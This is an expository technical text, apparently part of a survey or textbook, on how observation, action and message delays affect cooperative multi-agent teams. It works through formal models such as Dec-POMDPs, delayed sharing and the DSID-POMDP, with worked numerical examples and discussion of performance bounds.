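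Sintes and colleagues have answered both of these objections for constant delays. Their theorem allows each agent to have a different delay and any agent to influence any part of the state. Chen and colleagues were therefore right about which joint policies are available and how good the best one is, as long as the delays are constant, the agents can use their full histories and the start is warm. Their expectation about the algorithm is less safe, because a learning curve measured under action delay does not show how the same algorithm would learn under observation delay.

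Fu and colleagues are still right not to rely on the equivalence for the problem they study. Their delays are random, and Sintes and colleagues note that random delays would break the assumption that queued actions take effect in order. More importantly, the delays differ between entities within a single observation. An agent may see a nearby teammate one step late and a distant opponent three steps late. An action delay makes everything the agent knows older by the same number of steps, so it could account for one step of delay on both, but not for the opponent's two additional steps.

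## Why a delay costs a team more than a single agent

A single agent with a delayed observation remembers everything it has done since, so it can be wrong about the present only because of chance events. In a team, an agent can also be wrong because of its teammates' actions. It does not see what they did after its last observation. They may also be acting on older or newer observations than its own, and either problem can occur without the other.

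### What the teammates did in the meantime

Suppose the state is a single bit that an agent can flip or leave alone at every step. If no other agent can flip it, an agent that observes the bit $k$ steps late can work out the current value from that observation and its own flips since then, so the delay does not reduce its performance.

Now suppose a second agent can flip the same bit. Both agents observe the bit $k$ steps late, and neither sees the other's actions. To determine the bit's current value, the first agent has to determine whether its teammate flipped it an even or an odd number of times in the last $k$ steps.

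The first agent can work this out if it knows its teammate's policy and the teammate acts only on the newest observation, which both agents share. But learning agents also explore. With probability $e$, the teammate ignores its greedy action, the one it currently values most, and decides by a coin toss whether to flip. A single coin toss makes the total number of flips equally likely to be even or odd, whatever happened in the other steps. The first agent therefore infers the bit correctly if all $k$ actions were greedy, and half of the time otherwise:

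$$(1-e)^k + \tfrac12\big(1-(1-e)^k\big) = \frac{1+(1-e)^k}{2}.$$

Early in training, agents often act almost entirely at random. At $e=1$, after a delay of just one step, the agent has a 0.5 probability of being right about the bit, which is no better than guessing. At $e=0.05$, the probability is 0.975 after one step, about 0.93 after three and 0.80 after ten. With four teammates exploring at this rate, the probability after three steps falls to 0.77, because they have taken twelve actions the agent hasn't seen.

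At $e=0.2$ the formula is the same as for the switching target in the previous section. The teammate tosses a coin with probability 0.2, and the result differs from the greedy action half the time. It therefore departs from its greedy policy with probability 0.1 per step, the same probability with which the target switched sides. The first agent can't distinguish an exploring teammate from a random environment.

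Exploration usually stops after training, but teammates can remain unpredictable. If a teammate's flips depend on a private signal that is as random as a coin toss, the first agent is back at 0.5 even without exploration. During training, a teammate's greedy actions also change as it learns.

Predicting a teammate also takes a longer memory. Suppose the delay is three steps and it is now step 10. The newest bit the agents have received is from step 7, so the first agent must predict its teammate's actions at steps 7, 8 and 9. The teammate chose those actions after receiving the bits from steps 4, 5 and 6, so the first agent must remember those bits too. The augmented state, which is sufficient for a single agent, is not sufficient here because it contains only the bit from step 7 and the agent's own actions since then.

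### When the augmented state is still enough

The difficulty disappears if teammates cannot affect what the agent needs to predict. Sintes and colleagues proved this for teams in which the state divides into one part per agent, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, and each agent observes exactly its own part, $k_i$ steps late. The team must also have transition independence:

$$T(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} T_i(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i).$$

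There is then an optimal joint policy in which every agent uses only its *local augmented state*, which consists of the last $s_i$ it received and its own actions since then. The main step of the proof is the same as for a single agent, because the only actions in $T_i$ are the agent's own.

The agents still have a coordination problem because they share a reward and do not see one another's parts of the state. The theorem only means that delay does not add unseen teammate actions to that problem. The theorem does not apply to the bit, because both agents act on the same part of the state.

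Sintes and colleagues also tested what happens when the condition fails. They used the grid task from the previous section, now on a 6 × 6 grid divided by a wall with a single gap. The two agents again had delays of zero and three steps and learned from their local augmented states under either observation delay or action delay. When the agents could pass through each other, they learned equally well under both kinds of delay.

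In a second version, the environment cancelled any move that would have brought the agents within one cell of each other, so they could not go through the gap together. A cancelled move misleads the delayed agent. Suppose it last saw itself two cells before the gap and has since tried to move right three times. According to its augmented state, it should now be past the wall. If its teammate blocked one of those moves, it is still in the gap and will hit the wall when it turns towards its target.

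On average over ten runs, learning in this version was noisier under observation delay than under action delay and ended with a worse joint policy. Training lasted 600,000 episodes, ten times as long as in the version without collisions. The two delays are equivalent for full histories even when agents collide, so the difference probably arises because the local augmented state leaves out something the agents need. The resulting loss in reward is unknown, because no agents in the test used their full histories. Sintes and colleagues also attribute the advantage of action delay to this particular grid and expect that observation delay could do better in other tasks with interacting agents.

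### When one agent knows more than the other

Differences in delay between agents can lower a team's reward even if no action affects the state. Suppose two agents play the switching-target game, and the team earns 1 only if both pick the correct side. The first agent has a delay of one step and the second a delay of three. Playing alone, the first would be correct 90% of the time and the second 75.6%.

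If each agent follows its newest sighting, the team earns a reward when the target was on the same side three steps ago and one step ago, which has probability 0.82, and did not switch in the last step, which has probability 0.9. The expected reward is $0.82 \times 0.9 = 0.738$.

The first agent also remembers where the target was three steps ago. If it goes there instead, both agents always pick the same side, and the team's expected reward rises to 0.756 even though the first agent is right less often.

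The gain comes from the 18% of steps in which the two sightings differ. The newer sighting is then right nine times out of ten, but the second agent goes to the other side, so the team earns nothing if the first agent follows the newer sighting. If the first agent joins its teammate instead, the team earns a reward whenever the target has just switched back, which adds $0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.018$. No joint policy can earn more than 0.756, because the team is never rewarded when the second agent is wrong.

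The table shows what happens if the second agent's delay stays at three steps while the first agent's delay gets shorter.

| First agent's delay | Each follows its newest sighting | Best joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| 2 steps | 0.738 | 0.756 |
| 1 step | 0.738 | 0.756 |
| 0 steps | 0.756 | 0.756 |

Giving only one agent a faster sensor never helps this team. If that agent follows what its sensor shows, cutting its delay to two steps or one lowers the reward, and cutting it to zero only brings the reward back to 0.756. If both agents have a delay of one step, the team earns 0.9.

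The loss from a mismatch depends on the reward function. Suppose the team also receives a reward $c$ when exactly one agent is right. Following the newest sightings then yields $0.738 + 0.18c$, while agreeing on the old one still yields 0.756, so using the newer information is better when $c$ is above 0.1. Mismatches therefore reduce the reward most in tasks that need several agents to act correctly together. The two rescuers in the first section likewise did best to ignore their private signals when the penalty for splitting up was large.

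To match its teammate, the first agent has to know the teammate's delay exactly. If it assumes a delay of two steps instead of three and follows its two-step-old sighting, the team earns 0.738, no more than if it had ignored the delay. If it assumes four steps, the team earns 0.680. If it knows only that the delay is either one step or three, with equal probability, it does best to follow its newest sighting, for an expected reward of 0.819, compared with 0.828 if it knew which. Random delays can create this uncertainty at every step, because an agent does not see which observations its teammates have already received.

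### Why a shorter delay cannot lower the best possible value

Oliehoek and colleagues proved that shortening the communication delay never lowers the best value a team can achieve. In their model, each agent receives its own observations immediately and learns its teammates' complete histories $k$ steps late. At $k=0$, every agent knows what all of them have observed, so the team can act like a single agent in a POMDP. If $k$ is as long as the task, no information from teammates arrives in time to be useful, and the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

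Intuitively, a team with a shorter delay can do at least as well as a slower team, because its agents can ignore new information for one more step and then act exactly as the slower team would. The formal proof turns the team's problem into an MDP in which each state combines the history that all agents share with a joint plan for the next $k$ steps.

A chain of inequalities follows:

$$Q^* \le Q_{BG} \le Q_{POMDP} \le Q_{MDP}.$$

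All four functions give the expected total reward if the team takes a certain joint action after a certain joint history and acts optimally from then on. They differ in what the agents will know:

- $Q^*$ is the value without communication, as in a Dec-POMDP.
- $Q_{BG}$ is the value if teammates' histories arrive one step late. BG stands for Bayesian game, a game in which each player has some private information. Here, the private information is each agent's latest observation.
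- $Q_{POMDP}$ is the value if the agents share their observations instantly.
- $Q_{MDP}$ is the value if every agent will see the true state from the next step on.

The difference between instant and one-step-late communication comes down to the position of a maximum:

$$Q_{POMDP}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o}\mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{POMDP}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}'),$$

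$$Q_{BG}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) + \max_{\beta} \sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o}\mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, Q_{BG}(\mathbf{h}',\beta(\mathbf{o})).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}'$ is the joint history after the new actions and observations, and $\beta$ contains one rule per agent, mapping that agent's own observation to its action. With instant communication, the team can choose the best joint action for each combination of observations, but a one-step delay forces it to choose the individual rules before it knows the combination.

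Oliehoek and colleagues illustrate this with an invented two-agent problem. Each agent receives one of two observations, here called 1 and 2, and chooses between two actions, A and B. All four combinations of observations are equally likely.

| Observations | Best action with instant sharing | Value | Action under the best individual rules | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | B, B | 2.0 | B, B | 2.0 |
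| 1, 2 | A, B | 4.0 | B, B | 3.6 |
| 2, 1 | A, B | 4.4 | A, B | 4.4 |
| 2, 2 | B, A | 2.0 | A, B | 1.0 |
| Average | | 3.1 | | 2.75 |

Under the best rules, the second agent always plays B, while the first plays B after observing 1 and A after observing 2. When the first agent observes 1, it should play B if its teammate also observed 1 and A if its teammate observed 2. It can't tell which its teammate observed, so it plays B in both cases.

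Oliehoek and colleagues also compared the bounds on Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives it a private and unreliable hint about where the tiger is. The best joint policy has an expected total reward of 5.19 over three steps and 4.80 over four.

The search for this policy can discard a partial joint policy once an upper bound shows that it can't beat the best complete one found so far, so tighter bounds save work. For the four-step problem, the search examined 37.5 billion partial joint policies in five days with $Q_{MDP}$, 560 million in 1 hour and 39 minutes with $Q_{POMDP}$, and 301 million in 53 minutes with $Q_{BG}$.

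Planning as if the agents will soon know more than they really will can also lead to a bad policy. A faster method that plans one step at a time without backtracking found a four-step policy worth only 3.19 when it used $Q_{MDP}$, but found the optimal policy with either of the other two bounds. An agent following the $Q_{MDP}$ policy opens a door after two matching hints, while one following the optimal policy waits for three. $Q_{MDP}$ assumes that the tiger's position will be visible at the next step, so it assigns no value to listening again. Similarly, $Q_{POMDP}$ assigns no value to actions that help agents find out what their teammates have observed, although these can be very useful to a real team.

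The theorem is consistent with the target example because it compares the best joint policies. In the earlier table, the value of the best policy never falls as the first agent's delay gets shorter. The values in the other column fall at first because the agents keep following a fixed rule when their information changes. The theorem is about communication, but the same reasoning applies to observation delay because an agent with a shorter delay can wait before using what it has seen.

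To do this, it has to remember its earlier observations. If the agents can remember only their newest sighting, they can earn at most 0.756 when both have a delay of three steps. Giving the first agent fresher information, by cutting its delay to one step, lowers that maximum to 0.738 because the agent no longer has the old sighting it needs.

### Delayed sharing in control theory

Control theorists have studied such teams since the early 1970s. They use the term *information structure* for who knows what about a system, and when. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, define *$k$-step delayed sharing* as the structure in which agent $i$ has the information

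$$I_{i,t} = h_{i,t} \cup \bigcup_{j\neq i} h_{j,t-k}.$$

Each agent knows its own history up to now and its teammates' histories up to $k$ steps ago, as in the model of Oliehoek and colleagues. Mahajan and Mannan describe a related case in which two devices transmit over the same channel. Each device sees immediately whether it has a packet to send, but learns one step late whether the other device transmitted. If both transmit at the same time, neither packet gets through.

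Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP or a POMDP, works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best action for each state or belief separately. This is possible for a single agent because the value of a belief does not depend on the policy that led to it. In a team, an agent's expectations about its teammates depend on the policies they have been following, so the best decision at one step depends on the team's earlier policy as well as its later one. A single backward pass is therefore not enough. Oliehoek and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to compute $Q^*$.

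Under delayed sharing, the history that all agents share keeps growing. In 1971, Hans Witsenhausen asserted that agents could replace this history with a belief about the state at the time the shared history ends. Each agent would then need only this belief and its own recent observations and actions. This is true for a delay of one step, but in 1978 Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand published a counterexample for longer delays.

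A delay of more than one step is harder for a team because it hides teammates' actions as well as their observations. With a one-step delay, the shared history contains every past action, and an agent is missing only its teammates' newest observations. With a two-step delay, each teammate has also taken an action that the agent has not yet learned about. The agent can try to infer that action from the teammate's policy, but the policy may depend on details of the shared history that the belief leaves out. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) still describes longer delays as a challenge for the methods that solved the one-step case.

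A different approach works for any delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all agents share. At every step, the coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. No real coordinator is needed, because each agent can compute the prescriptions itself from the shared information.

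Their introductory example is a single decision by two agents. Both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each has two possible actions. An agent can receive four combinations of bits, so it has $2^4=16$ possible strategies, and the two agents have 256 joint strategies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, each agent has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator has to evaluate only 32 pairs.

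In the target game with delays of one and three steps, both agents know every sighting that is at least three steps old. The coordinator's best prescription for the first agent is to pick the side of the three-step-old sighting, regardless of what that agent has seen since.

Over many steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the true state and the agents' private information. Beliefs and dynamic programming work again, and the solution is optimal for the whole team. But instead of choosing actions, the coordinator chooses rules that map each agent's private observations to an action, and the number of rules grows doubly exponentially with the delay. Under $k$-step delayed sharing, each agent has $k$ private observations. If observations and actions are binary, there are $2^{2^k}$ possible rules per agent. Two agents have 16 pairs of rules at a delay of one step,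 256 at two steps and 65,536 at three.

In *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming*, Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026) give each agent its own value function and dynamic program, in which the agent chooses among actions rather than rules while its teammates' policies stay fixed. The agent's decision can then depend on a private belief and a common belief. The private belief uses everything the agent knows and covers both the present state and its teammates' private information, while the common belief uses only the shared history.

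Charalambous and colleagues present this as the solution to a problem open since Witsenhausen's paper. It restores important properties of ordinary dynamic programming, but it is weaker than the coordinator's result in that its equations characterize only *person-by-person optimal* policies. With such policies, no agent can improve the team's result by changing its own policy alone. They form a Nash equilibrium among players with the same payoff, which may be far from the best joint policy. Each agent's equations also depend on its teammates' optimal policies.

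The target game shows how weak person-by-person optimality can be. If both agents always pick left, they earn 0.5, and neither can improve on this alone because the team earns nothing whenever one of them picks right. This policy is therefore person-by-person optimal, although the team could earn 0.756. The team earns 0.738 when each agent follows its newest sighting, but that policy is not person-by-person optimal because the first agent could improve it by switching to the older sighting.

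## Formal models of delayed observation in teams

A formal model of a team with delays must specify what arrives late, whether the delay is fixed or random, whether the agents know its length, and what must be added to the state to make the process Markov. Published models differ on all four points. An early model delays each agent's actions by a fixed number of steps, and a more detailed one gives every entity in every agent's observation its own random delay. Other models delay only the messages between agents.

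### Pending actions as part of the state

Chen and colleagues introduced the *Delay-Aware Markov Game* in 2020. A Markov game resembles a Dec-POMDP, but each agent can have its own reward function, so it can also model competition.

Each agent $i$ has a fixed action delay of $k_i$ steps. Let $a_{i,j}$ again be the action of agent $i$ that takes effect at time $j$. The enlarged state contains the present state and every agent's pending actions:

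$$x_t = (s_t;\; a_{1,t},\dots,a_{1,t+k_1-1};\;\dots;\; a_{n,t},\dots,a_{n,t+k_n-1}).$$

At every step, the environment executes the first action in each queue, the other actions move up one place, and each agent appends its new choice at the end. Only the transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is random. Each agent's policy receives that agent's observation and queue, but not its teammates' queues.

Chen and colleagues proved that a set of policies produces the same process of states and rewards in this enlarged, delay-free game as in the original delayed game. Algorithms for ordinary Markov games can therefore learn in the enlarged one.

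Real delays are rarely a whole number of time steps. For such delays, Chen and colleagues point to an approximation from control engineering that treats whatever acts on the system during one step as a single "virtual" action. They also note that one agent's delay can spread to others. If a speaker's words are actions that take effect late, every listener hears them late.

The model applies to observation delay only through the equivalence in the second section, under which everything an agent observes is delayed by the same amount. Teams whose agents observe nearby things sooner than distant ones therefore need a different model.

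### A delay for every agent and entity

Fu and colleagues provide one with the *decentralized stochastic individual delay POMDP*, or DSID-POMDP, which Fu and colleagues presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It starts from a Dec-POMDP without delay and changes it as follows:

- Agent $i$'s observation has a separate part, $z_{ij}$, for each entity $j$.
- Each combination of an agent $i$ and an entity $j$ has its own delay $d_{ij}$ with its own probability distribution, which can depend on the state, for example on the distance between the two. No delay exceeds $d_{\max}$ steps. (Fu and colleagues write $T$ for this maximum, the usual letter for the transition function.)
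- The state contains the present state and the last $d_{\max}$ states: $x_t = (s_t, s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-d_{\max}})$.
- The actions, the possible observations and the rewards stay the same. The reward depends on the present state, however old the agents' observations are.

This is the enlarged hidden state that Wang and colleagues used for a single agent, now with a separate delay for each entity. If $s_{(d)}$ is the state $d$ steps ago, the transition function is

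$$P(x' \mid x,\mathbf{a}) = T(s'_{(0)} \mid s_{(0)},\mathbf{a}) \prod_{d=1}^{d_{\max}} \mathbf{1}\big[s'_{(d)} = s_{(d-1)}\big].$$

The first factor is the ordinary transition. Each factor in the product is 1 if the corresponding past state has moved back one place and 0 otherwise, and the oldest state drops out.

The observation function is

$$P(\mathbf{z} \mid x) = \prod_{i}\prod_{j}\;\sum_{d=0}^{d_{\max}} P(d_{ij}=d)\;\mathbf{1}\big[z_{ij} = s^{ij}_{(d)}\big]\;O(z_{ij} \mid s_{(d)}),$$

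where $s^{ij}_{(d)}$ is the information about entity $j$, from agent $i$'s perspective, in the state $d$ steps ago. For each agent and entity, the formula goes through the possible delays and adds up the probabilities of those that would produce the observation $z_{ij}$. If the prey was in the same place one and two steps ago, for example, both delays contribute to the probability of seeing it there.

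The formula as printed works only if the sensors are noise-free. The indicator requires the observation to match the past state exactly, but $O$ already gives the probability of each observation. With a noisy sensor, the probabilities of all observations would therefore sum to less than 1. Removing the indicator fixes this.

### Why a delay can grow by only one step at a time

An agent keeps its last observation of an entity until a newer one arrives. Every step of waiting makes that observation one step older, so the delay can grow by at most one per step. It can shrink by any amount when a new observation arrives:

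$$d_{ij,t} \le \min(d_{ij,t-1}+1,\; d_{\max}).$$

The preprint by Fu and colleagues has the strict sign $<$ here, which must be a slip, because then no delay could ever grow, and an agent that once saw an entity without delay would always do so. Their description of the software requires only that information received at one step is no older than the information received at the step before, which corresponds to $\le$. In one of their illustrations, an agent at step 3 still has information about a teammate from step 0, which the strict sign would rule out.

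A fixed delay of $k$ steps also satisfies the rule under Walsh and colleagues' starting convention, because the delay then starts at 0 and grows by one per step until it reaches $k$.

The rule changes how often each delay occurs. Suppose a simulator draws a delay of 0, 1 or 2 steps with equal probability at every step, but keeps the old observation if the drawn delay would break the rule. After a delay of 0, a draw of 2 results in a delay of 1. In the long run, the delay is 0 in a third of the steps, 1 in four ninths and 2 in two ninths, so the average is 0.89 steps instead of 1.

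It also creates a small gap in the definition, because the possible delays now depend on the previous delay, which $x_t$ does not contain. For the process to be Markov, the state must also include the latest delay for every agent and entity.

### Two predators and one prey

Suppose two predators and a prey move along a line, and observations are delayed by at most two steps. Predator 1 starts at position 0 and moves right, predator 2 starts at 14 and moves left, and the prey starts at 5. The prey runs from predator 1, then turns back at step 4. The table shows one possible sequence of delays for predator 1, which always knows its own position. Positions are in the order predator 1, predator 2, prey.

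| Step | True positions | Delay for predator 2 | Delay for prey | Predator 1 observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 14, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 14, 5 |
| 1 | 1, 13, 6 | 0 | 1 | 1, 13, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 12, 7 | 1 | 2 | 2, 13, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 11, 8 | 1 | 2 | 3, 12, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 10, 7 | 2 | 1 | 4, 12, 8 |

At step 3, predator 1 combines its own position from step 3, its teammate's from step 2 and the prey's from step 1. These three positions never occurred together. Predator 2 and the prey appear to be 6 apart, but they are actually 3 apart and were not 6 apart at any earlier step.

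The hidden state at step 3 is

$$x_3 = \big((3,11,8),\,(2,12,7),\,(1,13,6)\big).$$

If all three delays are equally likely for each entity, predator 1 receives this observation with probability $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$. Its previous delays were 1 and 2, so the growth rule allows all nine combinations. At step 2 the rule excluded some combinations, because predator 1 had just seen its teammate without delay and its next observation of that teammate could be at most one step old.

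At step 4, the new state $(4,10,7)$ enters at the front of $x_4$ and $(1,13,6)$ drops out. Predator 1's latest observation of the prey at step 3 could not have been from step 0, because that would be a delay of three steps, and under the model a newer observation always arrives by then.

Predator 2 has its own delays. If it sees the prey without delay at step 3, it heads for position 8 while predator 1 heads for position 6. The predators then act on different information about the same prey, as the two agents did in the target game of the previous section.

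Suppose predator 1 sees the prey at position 5 three times in a row. It can't tell whether the prey stood still or no newer observation arrived unless its observations have time stamps, which the definition does not include. Fu and colleagues, however, give information about the delays to their *compensators*, the learned models that estimate the present observation from delayed ones. One version receives the length of each delay, and another receives only a marker for whether an entry is delayed.

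### What the product formula assumes

Multiplying the probabilities for all agents and entities is correct only if their observations are independent given the enlarged state. Fu and colleagues mention that this independence can fail when several entities transmit over a single channel, because their signals can interfere with one another.

They also assume that each entity transmits information only about itself. If predator 2 also reports where it last saw the prey, predator 1 has two observations of the prey, one from its own sensor and one from its teammate. These can differ in age, so a single delay for the prey can't describe both.

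This assumption still allows some communication. In the *reference* task from the first section, an agent tells its partner which landmark to go to. The signal is formally part of the speaker's own state, so the model can delay it like any other observation, even though it specifies the listener's target.

### Still a Dec-POMDP, but a larger one

Once the state includes the latest delays, a DSID-POMDP is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. The enlarged state and the joint action determine the probability of each next state, the reward still depends on the present state and the joint action, and the enlarged state determines the probability of each observation. Each agent's policy still maps only that agent's history to actions. Methods for Dec-POMDPs therefore apply without modification. For any given maximum delay, the enlarged model is only polynomially larger than the original, so planning for it remains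 in NEXP.

The increase in size can still be considerable. With 100 states and a maximum delay of three steps, $x_t$ can take $100^4 = 10^8$ values, even before adding the latest delays. For two agents with five actions each, the Delay-Aware Markov Game with the same delay has

$$100 \times 5^3 \times 5^3 = 1{,}562{,}500$$

enlarged states, or 64 times fewer.

Storing actions can require a larger state space than storing state sequences. Each additional step of delay multiplies the number of state sequences by the number of states, and the number of action queues by the number of joint actions. Adding a third agent raises the number of joint actions from 25 to 125, which is more than the number of states. The Delay-Aware Markov Game then has 195,312,500 enlarged states, while the number of state sequences remains $10^8$.

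These numbers are upper limits, because many state sequences can never occur. If the environment is deterministic and there are 25 joint actions, each state has at most 25 possible successors, so at most $100 \times 25^3 = 1{,}562{,}500$ sequences of four states can occur. This is the same number as with queues of actions.

The two models also store different things because pending actions determine what will happen next, while an agent's delayed observation depends on what happened in the past. The simulator cannot work out where the prey was two steps ago from the present state and a queue of pending actions. The size of $x_t$ matters less for deep reinforcement learning than for tabular planning, since the simulator only has to keep a few past states in memory and the agents never receive $x_t$.

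### Messages that arrive late

In many teams, each agent sees its own surroundings immediately but receives its teammates' messages late. The $k$-step delayed sharing of the previous section is the classical case, in which every message contains a complete history and every agent knows the delay. Oliehoek and Spaan (2007), in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, studied a delay of one step. Because $Q_{BG}$, the value under this delay, is piecewise linear and convex over the joint belief, they could adapt Perseus, an approximate POMDP solver, to compute it.

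In newer models the delays are random. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIL2C*, use a *delay-aware Dec-POMDP*, or Da-Dec-POMDP. It adds a distribution of transmission times for messages between agents to the usual Dec-POMDP. They base these times on a model of wireless communication. If agent $i$ sends a message of $L$ bits to agent $j$, it arrives after

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{L}{B_{ij}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}_{ij})},$$

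where $B_{ij}$ is the bandwidth that the sender assigns to this message and $\mathrm{SNR}_{ij}$ is the ratio of received signal power to noise.

For example, with a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, a message of 1,000 bits takes 25 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth at the same power shortens this to about 16 milliseconds rather than 12.5, because the wider band also lets in twice as much noise.

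The agents can influence the delay. A sender can give more bandwidth and power to an important message, leaving less for others. Distance also affects the delay because it weakens the signal. Each agent observes information about the channel, so it has some idea of how long a message will take.

In VIL2C, a receiver waits for messages before it acts, up to a maximum time. Once it has enough of them, it signals its teammates to stop transmitting. A slow message can therefore delay an action as well as cause a loss of information. The Da-Dec-POMDP definition includes neither the waiting time nor the messages still in transit. This omission causes no problem if every transmission ends within one time step, but if a message took several steps, the next observation would depend on something outside the state, and the process would no longer be Markov.

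Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound for the return under communication delay:

$$J \ge J_{opt} - C\bar\tau,$$

where $J_{opt}$ is the return without delay, $\bar\tau$ the mean transmission time and $C$ a positive constant that depends on the task.

The bound predicts little unless $C$ is known. Suppose an agent in the switching-target example learns the target's side from a message that takes $k$ steps to arrive. The best average reward is $(1+0.8^k)/2$, and the smallest constant that satisfies the bound for every delay is $C=0.1$ per step. At a delay of ten steps, the best policy earns an average reward of 0.55, but the bound guarantees only that this reward is at least 0, which is true of any policy in this game.

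### A buffer for messages in transit

*Communication Gain and Delay Cost under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *delayed-communication partially observable Markov game* to model messages that take several steps to arrive. At each step, an agent chooses an action and the messages it will send. The environment draws a separate delay for each message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, and the agents do not see these delays.

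The enlarged state is $(s_t, \mathcal{B}_t)$, where the buffer $\mathcal{B}_t$ contains the messages in transit and any delivered messages that later deliveries depend on. The current buffer, the new messages and their delays determine the next buffer, so the process is Markov.

If several messages from the same sender arrive at once, the receiver gets only the newest. An older message can still arrive after a newer one. Suppose a sender's message from step 6 takes one step to arrive, while those from steps 4 and 5 take four and three steps. The receiver gets the message from step 6 at step 7. At step 8, the other two arrive together, and the receiver gets the one from step 5. The information it receives is therefore one step old at step 7 and three steps old at step 8, which the growth rule of the DSID-POMDP would not allow. Since the delays are hidden, the receiver may not notice that the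 second message it gets is older than the first.

If each message contains only the sender's position, late messages are nearly equivalent to late observations, and the DSID-POMDP can describe both. The difference matters when agents learn what to put into a message, because they can then include a prediction so that the message is still useful when it arrives.

### Testing a bound on the cost of late messages

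Gao and colleagues also derived a bound on the return that an agent loses by acting on delayed messages. Let $\pi^{timely}$ be a joint policy in which agent $i$ receives an up-to-date version of agent $j$'s message. Let $\pi^{delayed}$ be the same policy, except that agent $i$ receives the message that really arrived. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \max\big(0,\; J_i(\pi^{timely}) - J_i(\pi^{delayed})\big).$$

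The maximum is necessary because up-to-date information can lower the return under fixed policies. This happened in the target game when one agent acted on a more recent sighting than its teammate had.

The bound depends on how much the delay changes agent $i$'s choice of action. Gao and colleagues measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in units called nats:

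$$\Delta_t = D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid \text{timely message}) \,\big\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid \text{delayed message})\big).$$

If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, then

$$\mathcal{L}_i \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sqrt{\tfrac12\Delta_t}\Big],$$

where the average is over what happens under $\pi^{timely}$.

The first step of the proof is to write the difference between the two returns as a sum over time steps. Each term compares the action distributions under the two policies at one step, assuming that the team follows $\pi^{delayed}$ afterwards. Since the discounted return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, each term is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the *total variation distance* between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions.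 This distance is at most $\sqrt{\Delta_t/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, which completes the proof.

To see how informative the bound is, suppose $\Delta_t$ has the same value $\Delta$ at every step. The discounted sum then equals $\sqrt{\Delta/2}/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2}}.$$

But no two policies can differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in any case. The bound improves on this trivial limit only if

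$$\Delta < 2(1-\gamma)^2.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.02 nats. An agent that would choose between two actions with equal probability after a timely message, but chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after a delayed one, has a gap of 0.0204 nats, which exceeds this threshold. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.0002 nats.

The bound is even less useful for agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value, as VDN and QMIX agents do after training. If the timely and the delayed message lead to different actions, the divergence is infinite. The step of the proof before Pinsker's inequality still gives a finite bound, because it uses the total variation distance, which is 1 in this case.

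In the switching-target example, a one-step-old message leads to the wrong side in 10% of steps. The true loss is 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. The total variation version of the bound gives $2/0.1^2 \times 0.1 = 20$, although the return in this game always lies between 0 and 10. The bound is this loose because the proof allows every changed action to turn the best possible future into the worst, while a wrong guess in this game loses only one step's reward.

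Gao and colleagues use the bound to motivate a training signal. It does not have to be tight for that, because a smaller gap may still go with a smaller loss. During training, however, they measure the gap on a substitute policy calculated from a critic. The corresponding bound has two extra terms for how the substitute differs from the agent's real policy, so it can be even looser.

### Teams that can talk only at certain times

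The models so far assume that a message is always in transit, but a rescue team may lose contact completely and regain it later. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) describes this with a *semi-decentralized POMDP*, in which the time until an agent can next share information is random and can depend on the state and the agents' actions.

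When agents are in contact, they share their histories on a common "blackboard" and can choose their actions together. An agent without contact records only its own actions and observations in its memory and acts alone. The model adds the time until each agent's next contact to the state, and keeps the blackboard's memory and the agents' memories separately.

Suppose two agents are in contact at step 4 and not again until step 9. At step 8, each agent's latest information from its teammate is four steps old. At step 9, each receives everything it missed. With a fixed sharing delay of three steps, each agent instead receives one more step of its teammate's history at every step but stays three steps behind.

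Since actions can affect communication, agents can choose to restore contact. In one test problem, an aircraft and a boat have to move a patient to a hospital and can share information only in certain positions near the pickup and drop-off sites. A good joint policy has to account for whether the information is worth the journey.

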